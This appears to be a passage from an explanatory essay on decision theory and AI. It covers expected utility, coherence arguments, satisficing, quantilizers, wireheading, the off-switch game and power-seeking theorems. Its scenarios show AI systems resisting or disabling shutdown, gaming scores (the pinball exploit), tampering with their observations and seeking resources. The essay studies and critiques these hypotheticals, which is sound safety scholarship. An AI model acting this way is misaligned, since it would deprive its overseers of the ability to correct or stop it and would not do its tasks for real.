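Causal decision theory counts only what her action would bring about. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing she does now can change that. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, then

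EU(one box) = q × $1,000,000

EU(two boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this argument, and it hardly matters to the argument for taking one box, because under evidential decision theory, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

The causal argument for taking both boxes looks like the reasoning of a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. He doesn't study for his exam because he thinks the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He has forgotten that studying makes him more likely to pass. People who would take one box think two-boxers make much the same mistake, since people who take one box usually find a million dollars in it. Defenders of two-boxing answer that studying causes people to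 pass exams, whereas leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't cause the million to be in the other box.

One-boxers also point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that this only shows that the predictor rewards irrational people, each of whom could have had another $1,000. Their case is stronger when nobody is handing out rewards. Suppose a gene makes people fond of liquorice and also gives them headaches, while liquorice itself is harmless. Giving up liquorice would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it wouldn't prevent any headaches. An evidential theorist can try to agree that there is no reason to give it up, because somebody who craves liquorice already has her evidence about the gene and learns nothing more by eating it. That answer is harder to give in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is forecasting the choice itself.

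An AI could face a similar problem if it had to deal with a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If the players think exactly alike and know it, each should cooperate according to evidential decision theory and betray according to causal decision theory. So knowing the goals of two copies of an AI would not be enough to predict whether they would cooperate.

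Some causal decision theorists add that a rational person who expected to meet the predictor should first try to become the sort of person who takes one box. People may find this difficult, but an AI that could edit its own program might not. It could start out following causal decision theory and then replace it with another rule, with the same goal of getting the money.

### Deriving utilities from preferences

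In Yudkowsky's penicillin example, somebody has to supply the utilities before the calculation can start. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to go in the other direction and derive utilities from an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the idea with a choice of holidays. Somebody likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether she thinks Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose this happens when the lottery gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If we set Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, then

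U(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75

We could equally have set Cardiff at 5 and Amsterdam at 1, which would put Bangkok at 4. The numbers only show how the gaps between the cities compare, so Cardiff could be her dream holiday or just the least bad option.

This method assumes that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, we can describe her as doing so if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms:

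- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: this rules out circles like the one with tea, coffee and juice, and it applies to "at least as good as" as well as to "prefers".
- Independence: if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. Since she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she must also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.
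- Continuity: if she ranks Bangkok between the other two, then some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is better than Bangkok, and another is worse.

Some fairly natural preferences violate continuity. Suppose the delivery AI wants the parcel to arrive but won't accept any risk of killing somebody, however small. It would then rank no lottery between a safe delivery and a fatal accident above staying at the depot, so it would never start the van.

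These four axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, whatever the agent wants. An AI whose goal is to count sand could satisfy them all. We can construct a utility function from preferences that satisfy the axioms, but the function is not itself an axiom. Calling a terminal goal an axiom, in the sense that the utility function comes first, therefore reverses the order of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

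The comparison still works for an AI whose programmer wrote a utility function into it. That function helps cause the AI's choices, and we can derive the choices from it once we know the rest of the system. But if we worked out an AI's utilities by watching what it chooses, saying that it chose Cardiff because Cardiff had the higher utility explains nothing. The numbers may still be useful, since the three we found for the holidays are enough to predict her choice between any two lotteries over those cities. But they only summarize her preferences and don't include her reasons for liking Cardiff.

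### Must a capable agent have a utility function?

Many writers on AI have argued that a capable AI will behave as if it had a utility function even if nobody gives it one. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* questions why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. The usual answer is that an agent without a consistent utility function will throw away things it values.

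The person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea shows how this could happen. Suppose she has juice and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one she prefers. She swaps the juice for coffee, the coffee for tea and the tea for juice. She now has the same drink and three pence less, and a trader could repeat this until she had no money left. Philosophers call this a money pump. A very capable AI would presumably avoid it. If violating the other axioms also leaves an agent open to such exploitation, the AI should satisfy them all, and we can treat it as maximising expected utility.

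In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, objects that no theorem supports this argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with traps or losses. Money-pump arguments do, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent would respond to a series of offers, and Thornley thinks one of these assumptions is probably false.

Thornley mainly disputes completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose a man can't decide between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album. If he were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make him prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so he neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap has no utility function, because a utility function gives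 each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The man may still pick one if he has to, but that doesn't make him indifferent.

In a money pump, the man starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, which his preferences allow. He then swaps the album for the same egg with a scratch on it, which they also allow, and ends up with a scratched egg when he could have kept a perfect one. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Having given up the perfect egg, the man refuses the scratched one and keeps the album. As long as he knows in advance what offers are coming and can plan for them, this policy protects him from every money pump of this kind. If his preferences are transitive, it also never makes him act against them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Sami Petersen with a more formal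 version of the same result.

Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book contains the most thorough set of money-pump arguments, but its arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. If Thornley is right, they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences. One could reasonably object that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too strictly, and that it is still useful to know which agents are open to which traps, but this doesn't show that every capable AI must have a utility function. The policy also makes such agents harder to predict, because we need to know what they have turned down as well as what they prefer. For example, a man who has never owned the perfect egg might well take the scratched one instead of the album.

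Developers might accidentally make an AI's preferences complete. They often train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people usually have to pick one and can't say that the two aren't comparable. An AI that learned from such data might confidently rank eggs against albums, but that would be a result of how people collected the data.

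Rohin Shah raised a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), which is that we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever action the robot would take at each point in its history and 0 to every other action. No trader can exploit this robot. The woman with the drinks needn't be inconsistent either, if she really wants juice that she has swapped for tea.

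Shah's claim that every agent maximises a utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents can't have one, because Shah is describing behaviour and Thornley is describing preferences. If "the AI has a utility function" means only that some function fits what the AI does, the claim is true of everything, including the twitching robot, and we can't use it to predict that the AI will seek power. If it means that the AI compares all outcomes on one scale, it would help us predict much more, but the money-pump arguments don't prove it.

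Shah agrees that nobody would want to build a superintelligent twitching robot. He thinks people may well build AIs that pursue goals, and that an AI with an explicitly written utility function would usually pursue them, because such a function has to be fairly simple. But he argues that these are claims about what people build, and that they don't follow from the axioms alone.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the old argument still has some merit. An actual AI has particular preferences and beliefs, not whatever set would make its behaviour look consistent. If it notices that they lead it in circles, it has a motive to change them, which will change its behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that advanced AI needn't be coherent but will be under some pressure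 to become so. This seems right for an AI that already cares about results. Unlike a robot that simply twitches, a courier that wants parcels to arrive has good reason to stop driving in circles.

The pressure on an agent to be coherent depends on how much incoherence harms it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on the work of the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can have substantial drawbacks and only limited benefits. Circular preferences do no harm until somebody knows about them and can exploit them. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can easily produce a circle. If one director ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Companies survive this, partly because their rivals seldom get to set the board's agenda.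 They lose far more money to people who lie to them or know something they don't. An AI's developers might therefore do better to teach it to detect fraud than to remove every circular preference.

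## How does an agent's idea of success change what it does?

If a workshop owner tells an AI to "make paperclips", the AI can't use that goal to choose between plans until she specifies how many she wants, when she needs them, and how sure the AI should be that it has made them. These details make up the AI's success criterion, and changing them can change what the AI does even if its beliefs and options stay the same.

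Suppose the AI can hire one of three machines. The small one has a 0.90 chance of making exactly 1,000,000 paperclips by Thursday. The large one has a 0.99 chance of making 1,200,000, but not until next Monday. An experimental one has a 0.50 chance of making 5,000,000 by Thursday. A machine that fails makes none. If the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, it should compare the average number each machine would make. Under the other criteria, it should compare each machine's chance of meeting the criterion.

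| Success criterion | Small | Large | Experimental | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as possible | 900,000 | 1,188,000 | 2,500,000 | Experimental |
| At least a million | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Large |
| Exactly a million | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | Small |
| At least a million by Friday | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | Small |
| Good enough: any plan with at least a 0.85 chance of at least a million | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Small or large |

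Even these criteria don't specify whether the AI may throw away surplus paperclips. If it may, the large machine gives it a 0.99 chance of ending up with exactly a million, so it should hire that one instead. Two of the machines meet the "good enough" criterion, which gives the AI no reason to choose one over the other.

### Finished but never certain

Bostrom argued that an AI might not stop after making a fixed number of paperclips, although that goal seems safer than making as many as possible because it has a stopping point. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to one chapter of his book, describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Its cameras might be faulty or its memories false, so it can never be certain that it has made ten, and it always gains more by becoming surer than by doing nothing. Bostrom feared that such an AI would turn most of the resources it could reach into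 equipment for its goal.

Say that the AI gets a utility of 1 if there are ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, and is 0.99 sure that it has succeeded. Counting them again doesn't create any paperclips, but it lets the AI find a shortfall and make up the difference. If a recheck would put right nine shortfalls out of ten, the probability of success becomes

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999

The recheck therefore raises the AI's score from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. If there is no penalty for effort, the AI will recheck, then recheck again for a gain of 0.0009, and so on forever. If each recheck carries a penalty of 0.01, rechecking once gives a score of 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989. This is less than the 0.99 it already has, so the AI stops without rechecking.

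Even a much smaller penalty, one billionth per recheck, would stop the AI after seven rechecks, because the eighth would not be worth it. All the rechecks together can never add more than 0.01, so the AI would also reject any single scheme with a penalty above that, such as covering an island with paperclip scanners. Bostrom's case therefore depends on an AI that cares about nothing except its paperclips. People rarely keep rechecking like this because they have other things to do.

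Adding a penalty helps only if it covers the things we would mind losing. An AI penalized for using electricity but not land would look for checks that used little electricity, however much land they took. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a similar problem with telling an AI to keep its side effects small. The AI might try so hard to reduce them to zero that it exploited a subtle flaw in how its designers measured them.

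If an AI's goal is to make paperclips by Friday, it has no reason to carry on after Friday, because nothing it does then can change how many there were by the deadline. It might still go to great lengths before then. A goal of making them "as soon as possible" is less safe than it sounds, because it encourages the AI to be quick but sets no time after which further checking is pointless.

### Settling for good enough

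The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for aiming at an acceptable result rather than the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the examples of an animal that needs enough food to survive the night and a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that will do. The paper studies a simple learner that tries different options while its results fall short of a target. If the target is too high, the learner never settles on an option. An AI that would accept only complete certainty would presumably never settle either.

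An AI that only needs a good enough chance of success can stop early, but it doesn't have to. In Arbital's example, somebody wants an AI to paint one car pink. If the AI maximises the probability that at least one car is pink, it will prefer a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. If spending a little more energy always raises the chance slightly, it will use all the energy it can get. Suppose its designers tell it instead that any plan with at least a 0.95 chance will do. It may now paint the car and stop, but it may also choose a plan that uses all the energy in the universe, since that plan meets the 0.95 threshold too.

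What this AI does depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it starts with the simplest plan and takes the first acceptable one, it will probably just paint the car. The designers have to specify that order, because it doesn't follow from the target.

Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that one acceptable plan for the AI may be to turn itself into a maximiser. He imagines an AI with a target of nine expected paperclips, which it reaches once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so the AI wouldn't normally lower the expected number of paperclips by becoming one. If the AI can edit its own program, becoming a maximiser could be easier than working out a complicated plan.

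A reader of the essay proposed a case in which nothing else seems to work. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows she would accept the nine because they meet her target.

EU(stay a satisficer) = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

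EU(become a maximiser) = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

Only the second option meets Sally's target before the coin toss, so she rewrites herself. Another reader pointed out that she could instead decide beforehand to refuse the nine paperclips and keep to that decision. This is a fair answer, although she would then act just as a maximiser would in this game.

Armstrong's title overstates his argument. A satisficer would find it acceptable, and sometimes convenient, to become a maximiser, but it needn't want to. This is still a problem for designers who were relying on it to stay undemanding, because it may become a maximiser anyway.

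Readers also disagreed about what the target should limit. A gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips produces ten on average, so it meets a target of nine expected paperclips even though it will almost certainly produce none. The designers could avoid this by making any paperclips after the ninth worthless to the AI. The gamble would then be worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the AI would do far better to make nine paperclips. But if the AI maximised this new utility, it would, like Bostrom's AI, always have a reason to become more certain that it had made nine.

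### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent, called a quantilizer, that tries to do well without looking for the best action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If there are 1,000 equally likely actions and *q* is 0.1, it picks one of the best 100.

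A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection. This limits the harm it can be expected to do. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of an action, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) the harm it does, which can be zero but not negative. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q,

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) · c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. MIRI uses the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose that one ordinary strategy in 10,000 would cause a crash, with a harm of 1,000, and the rest do no harm. Choosing a strategy in the ordinary way then has an expected harm of 0.1. For a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1, the worst case is that all the crash-causing strategies are profitable enough to fall in the top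 tenth. It then has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, and an expected harm of 1. If crashing the market is the most profitable strategy, a maximiser will do it for certain, with a harm of 1,000.

A smaller *q* brings better results by the AI's own measure but allows more harm. With a *q* of 0.01, the harm can be up to 100 times the ordinary level. With a *q* of 1, the AI imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero, it looks for the best thing that any person might conceivably do.

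According to MIRI, quantilization also addresses Armstrong's problem. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but people rarely do it, so an AI that samples from what people do would rarely do it either. This protection would weaken if people began routinely handing their work to powerful AIs.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where we would get a heap we could trust. This is a serious problem for the tasks people most want advanced AI to do. If nobody knows how to cure a disease, even the best tenth of what doctors would try may not cure it. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An AI that picked from the top tenth of its options on each of three days could make a harmful three-day sequence 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as if it had picked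 from all of them.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the score didn't quite match what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, a program could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than programs trained to maximise the score. But they clearly beat programs that simply imitated human players on only one task, which involved a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than those programs on the other two. Much of the quantilizers' advantage over the maximisers therefore seems to have come from copying people.

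AI developers already use a related method called best-of-n, in which a model produces *n* answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than *n* times as likely as it is in a single draw, so picking the best of ten has the same limit as a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare way to cheat depends on how likely the model is to produce it and how many answers it draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that choosing more strictly by an imperfect score can improve the answers up to a point and then make them worse.

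Choosing actions less strictly has helped robots a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested picking at random among 75 candidate actions, with better odds for those that scored well. The robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely without any selection, and the better settings raised this by about eight or nine percentage points. When the preference for high scores was too weak, most of the gain disappeared. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an AI optimise less strongly in general would reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile. It presents training AIs to plan over short periods as more promising, which is closer to giving them a deadline.

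### Paperclips or pictures of paperclips

The AI's success has so far depended on how many paperclips there are. Suppose it depends instead on what a camera in the workshop shows. The AI could then succeed by putting a photograph of a million paperclips in front of the lens.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. An agent that wants reward can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. An agent with a goal defined by what it observes can show itself whatever counts as reaching the goal. An agent that wants to predict its observations can make them predictable. Ring and Orseau argue that all three would use the box, and that only an agent that wants to learn about its environment would not use it constantly, because it would learn nothing from the box.

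The reward-seeking agent would use the box even if it weren't certain that the box exists. If *P* is the probability that the box exists, and the full reward is 1, using it is worth at least *P*. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 if it leaves the box alone in a world that contains one, and assume it gets the full reward in a world that doesn't. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most 0.5*P* + (1 − *P*), so using the box is better when *P* is above 2/3.

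This agent has made no mistake by its own criterion. Its designers wanted a reward of 1 to mean that it had done its job, but they gave it the goal of getting the reward. Leaving it alone with its box may also be dangerous. Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can alter an agent's program, the best reward-seeking agent will, under certain conditions, behave exactly like one whose only goal is to survive.

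*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments aren't complete proofs, and proposes that an agent's utility should depend on its model of the environment rather than directly on its observations. An AI that wanted paperclips in this sense would predict that using the photograph would leave the workshop empty, so it would have no reason to use it. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that a bad model would cause much simpler failures anyway. For example, somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself while drying her hair. This is true, but designers would still have to specify which part of the AI's model represents paperclips, and the AI may have learned that model for itself.

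*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward an agent observes, which the agent may have tampered with, from a true utility function that the agent doesn't know. The agent can then treat the reward as evidence about what it should achieve, so tampering with the reward would only leave the agent less well informed.

### Not knowing what counts as success

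An AI that doesn't know what counts as success may have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a simple model. A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot runs the paperclip workshop and finds an old wire sculpture in the owner's garage. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she regards the sculpture as scrap and a 0.4 chance that she treasures it. Turning it into paperclips is worth +10 to her if it is scrap and −10 if she treasures it. Switching the robot off is worth 0. If the owner knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, she will stop the robot only if she treasures the sculpture.

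EU(act) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

EU(wait) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot should therefore wait. The difference of 4 is the expected harm the owner prevents by being able to say no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the owner chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

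A robot that is uncertain what its owner wants has reason to leave its off switch working only if her decision to use it is evidence of what she wants. If the switch were as likely to be pressed as not, whatever she wanted, waiting would be worth only 1, while disabling the switch would be worth 2.

People also make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, then

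EU(wait) = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. But suppose the robot has studied her for years and is now 99 per cent sure that the sculpture is scrap. Acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it should ignore her if she is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also use a less pessimistic model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

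The sculpture example points to the most serious objection. The robot defers because it has something to learn from the owner, so it has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. This matters little if its confidence is justified, but the owner most needs to stop a robot that is confidently wrong. Designers can't solve this just by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

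The model makes other assumptions that may fail in practice. It assumes that waiting does no harm, although a car that waited for permission to brake could kill somebody. It also assumes that the robot can learn what its owner wants only from her decision. If the robot could learn this in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, when the person isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But its example assumes that the robot and the person start with the same beliefs about what she is likely to want, which the paper calls unlikely in real applications.

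The robot still has a fixed terminal goal, which is to do what is best by its owner's preferences. It is uncertain only about what those preferences are, like someone who is determined to buy a friend the present he would like most but doesn't know what that is. If the owner presses the switch, the robot changes its estimate of what she wants, but its terminal goal stays the same. In the game, it would serve her neighbour instead only if it learned that she would like it to. Its designers would still have to decide whose preferences count, what counts as evidence of them, and whether "what she wants" means what she wants now or what the robot could persuade her to want.

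## Do the same means serve almost any goal?

The predictions so far all started from a known goal, such as counting sand or delivering a parcel. Even if we don't know what an AI wants, we may be able to guess some of what it would do. People with very different ambitions nearly all want money and good health, because these help with most other things. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that philosophers have long used this idea. John Rawls, for instance, based part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which he thought any reasonable person would want, whatever else she hoped for in life.

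The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar claim about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that all advanced AI systems would probably have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the AI might struggle to resist. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, even though most people file them whatever else they want.

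### Bostrom's list

Bostrom names five goals of this kind:

- Self-preservation: an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it is still around.
- Goal preservation: an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later.
- Cognitive enhancement: a more intelligent or better-informed agent makes better decisions.
- Better technology: this lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy.
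- Resources: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

He adds conditions to most of these. Becoming more intelligent takes time and effort, and an agent that can get good advice from others may not need to. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life and then digests part of its own brain. New technology can also frustrate some people's goals, as mechanised looms frustrated those of handloom weavers. Collecting resources makes sense only if an agent can do it easily and has a use for them, and its rivals may have taken them already.

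Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI with no rivals would have far more reason to expand. It could build a spaceship that lands on other planets and copies itself, collecting resources from much of the universe with a single launch. Even an AI that cared only about the Earth could use the extra material for defences and computers. But he doesn't claim we could foresee its actions in detail. We might expect it to look for energy without being able to guess how, since it may use methods we haven't thought of.

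### One outcome or three

Suppose an AI is in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to outcome A. The right door leads to a hall, from which the AI can go on to outcome B, C or D. It can't turn back, and it will spend so long with whichever outcome it reaches that its time in the hall hardly matters. We don't know its goal, so we give each outcome a random value between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the same distribution. All four outcomes are equally likely to get the highest value, and three of them are behind the right door, so the right door is best in three draws out of four.

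This is true even if the AI doesn't enjoy having choices, because its favourite outcome is more likely to be on the side with more outcomes.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result of this kind. They define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a single draw averages 1/2 and the highest of three draws averages 3/4, so the hall gives the AI more power than outcome A.

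We can also make the point without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes, and A gets the highest value in only 6 of them, so in this sense "most" goals favour the right door. The argument also works if A is shutdown, because an AI that has been switched off stays off, while a running AI can still reach several other states. Turner and colleagues show that in many environments of this kind, most reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open.

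They assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always does whatever is best according to its reward function. They don't cover the imperfect policies that real AI systems learn, which they leave to future work. They also give every rearrangement of the values equal weight when they say "most". But if we know the AI wants outcome A, we know it will take the left door.

The result also depends on how far ahead the AI looks. An AI that cares only about the next moment would compare outcome A with standing in the hall. If we draw the hall's value from the same distribution as the others, each door is best half the time.

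An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment where one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another leads to one with 2/3. The action that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because seeking power can be a detour.

### From useful to catastrophic

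*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that predictions of disaster need much more than these theorems provide. Even if power would help agents achieve many different goals, not many agents might pursue it. And even if many did pursue some power, they might not go so far as to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others.

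The corridor example leaves out what the AI would sacrifice, or whom it would harm, to reach the hall. Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI. Engineers who train a machine to shut down on command are trying to give shutdown the highest value, so it hardly matters to them that 18 of the 24 arrangements favour staying on. This is a strong objection to treating 3/4 as the probability that an actual AI would resist shutdown. But neither the objection nor a theorem about all possible goals shows whether the engineers will succeed.

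Thorstad also discusses an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which models an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe to get the highest total utility. The agent will want to strip a region it is indifferent to if it can use the resources better elsewhere. Suppose a load of steel on Earth would add 2 to the agent's utility if moved to Mars and nothing if left on Earth. The agent sends the steel to Mars. If the agent cares about people on Earth, so that leaving them the steel adds 3, it leaves the steel on Earth. The danger in this model comes from the agent's indifference to us, which is part of its terminal goal.

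Thorstad also extends Müller and Cannon's complaint to these theorems. He thinks the AI they describe is wise enough to defeat humanity but too simple to appreciate the reasons against doing so. The complaint is less convincing against Turner and colleagues' theorem, because a policy that is optimal for a given reward function is optimal however sophisticated the agent is, as long as what the agent wants doesn't change. But Thorstad is right that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to argue, not just assume, that the AI would lack moral motivation.

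### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's list by imagining Sia, a perfectly rational superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about. He draws her desires at random, favouring no outcome over any other, and assumes that how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes the rest.

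Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get rich with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say which actions have few drawbacks for Sia until we know what she wants. If her only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, spending an hour improving her mind has a serious drawback, because it could delay the milk.

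Given any two options with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is biased towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose she can have one outcome for certain, toss a coin between two others, or enter a lottery with equal chances of four more. A lottery mixes outcomes she likes with ones she doesn't, so its expected utility tends to be middling. The certain outcome is therefore the most likely of the three options to be the best, and also the most likely to be the worst. If her desires follow a bell curve, she will choose the certain outcome about 38 per cent of the time, the coin toss 33 per cent and the lottery 29 per cent. These figures match those in one of Gallow's illustrations.

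This is a small bias, and it doesn't clearly support Bostrom's list. For example, Sia might find it harder to predict what she would do after making herself more intelligent, which would count slightly against making that change.

Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards options that offer more choices later. Suppose Sia knows that a different prize will be on offer each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. Today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. But the bias towards more choices can also lead her to risk her survival. Suppose she can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Only one plan stays safe from the start, while many begin with a round of roulette. Gallow concludes that, other things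 being equal, Sia will probably play.

The roulette result relies heavily on the assumption that her desires for different outcomes are unrelated. Under that assumption, she might love surviving after two rounds and hate surviving after one. An AI that wanted to count sand could go on counting in both cases, so it would value them almost equally and stay safe.

One reader of Gallow's draft objected that comparing complete plans can hide what the best plans have in common. In the corridor, outcomes A and B are equally likely to be the better of the two, but the best of the four outcomes is usually behind the right door. Similarly, most of the best plans might begin with better technology, even if each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one.

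Suppose a dial starts at 0 and an agent wants to turn it as close as possible to a target picked at random between −10 and 10. The agent has ten moves, each of which can turn the dial by up to 0.1. If it spends the first move getting a better tool, each of the other nine can turn the dial by up to 1. Without the tool it can reach anything between −1 and 1, and with the tool anything between −9 and 9. The tool lets the agent get closer to the target in 90 per cent of cases and makes no difference in the rest.

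Gallow replied to the reader that more plans begin with seeking power, but that such plans also tend to leave more to chance. He didn't know which effect would be stronger in the reader's example. With the dial, nothing is left to chance, so the tool is easily the better choice. An AI that rewrote its own code might be much less sure of the result.

Gallow also warns that being *more* likely to do something isn't the same as being likely to do it. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't choose either.

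### More than what?

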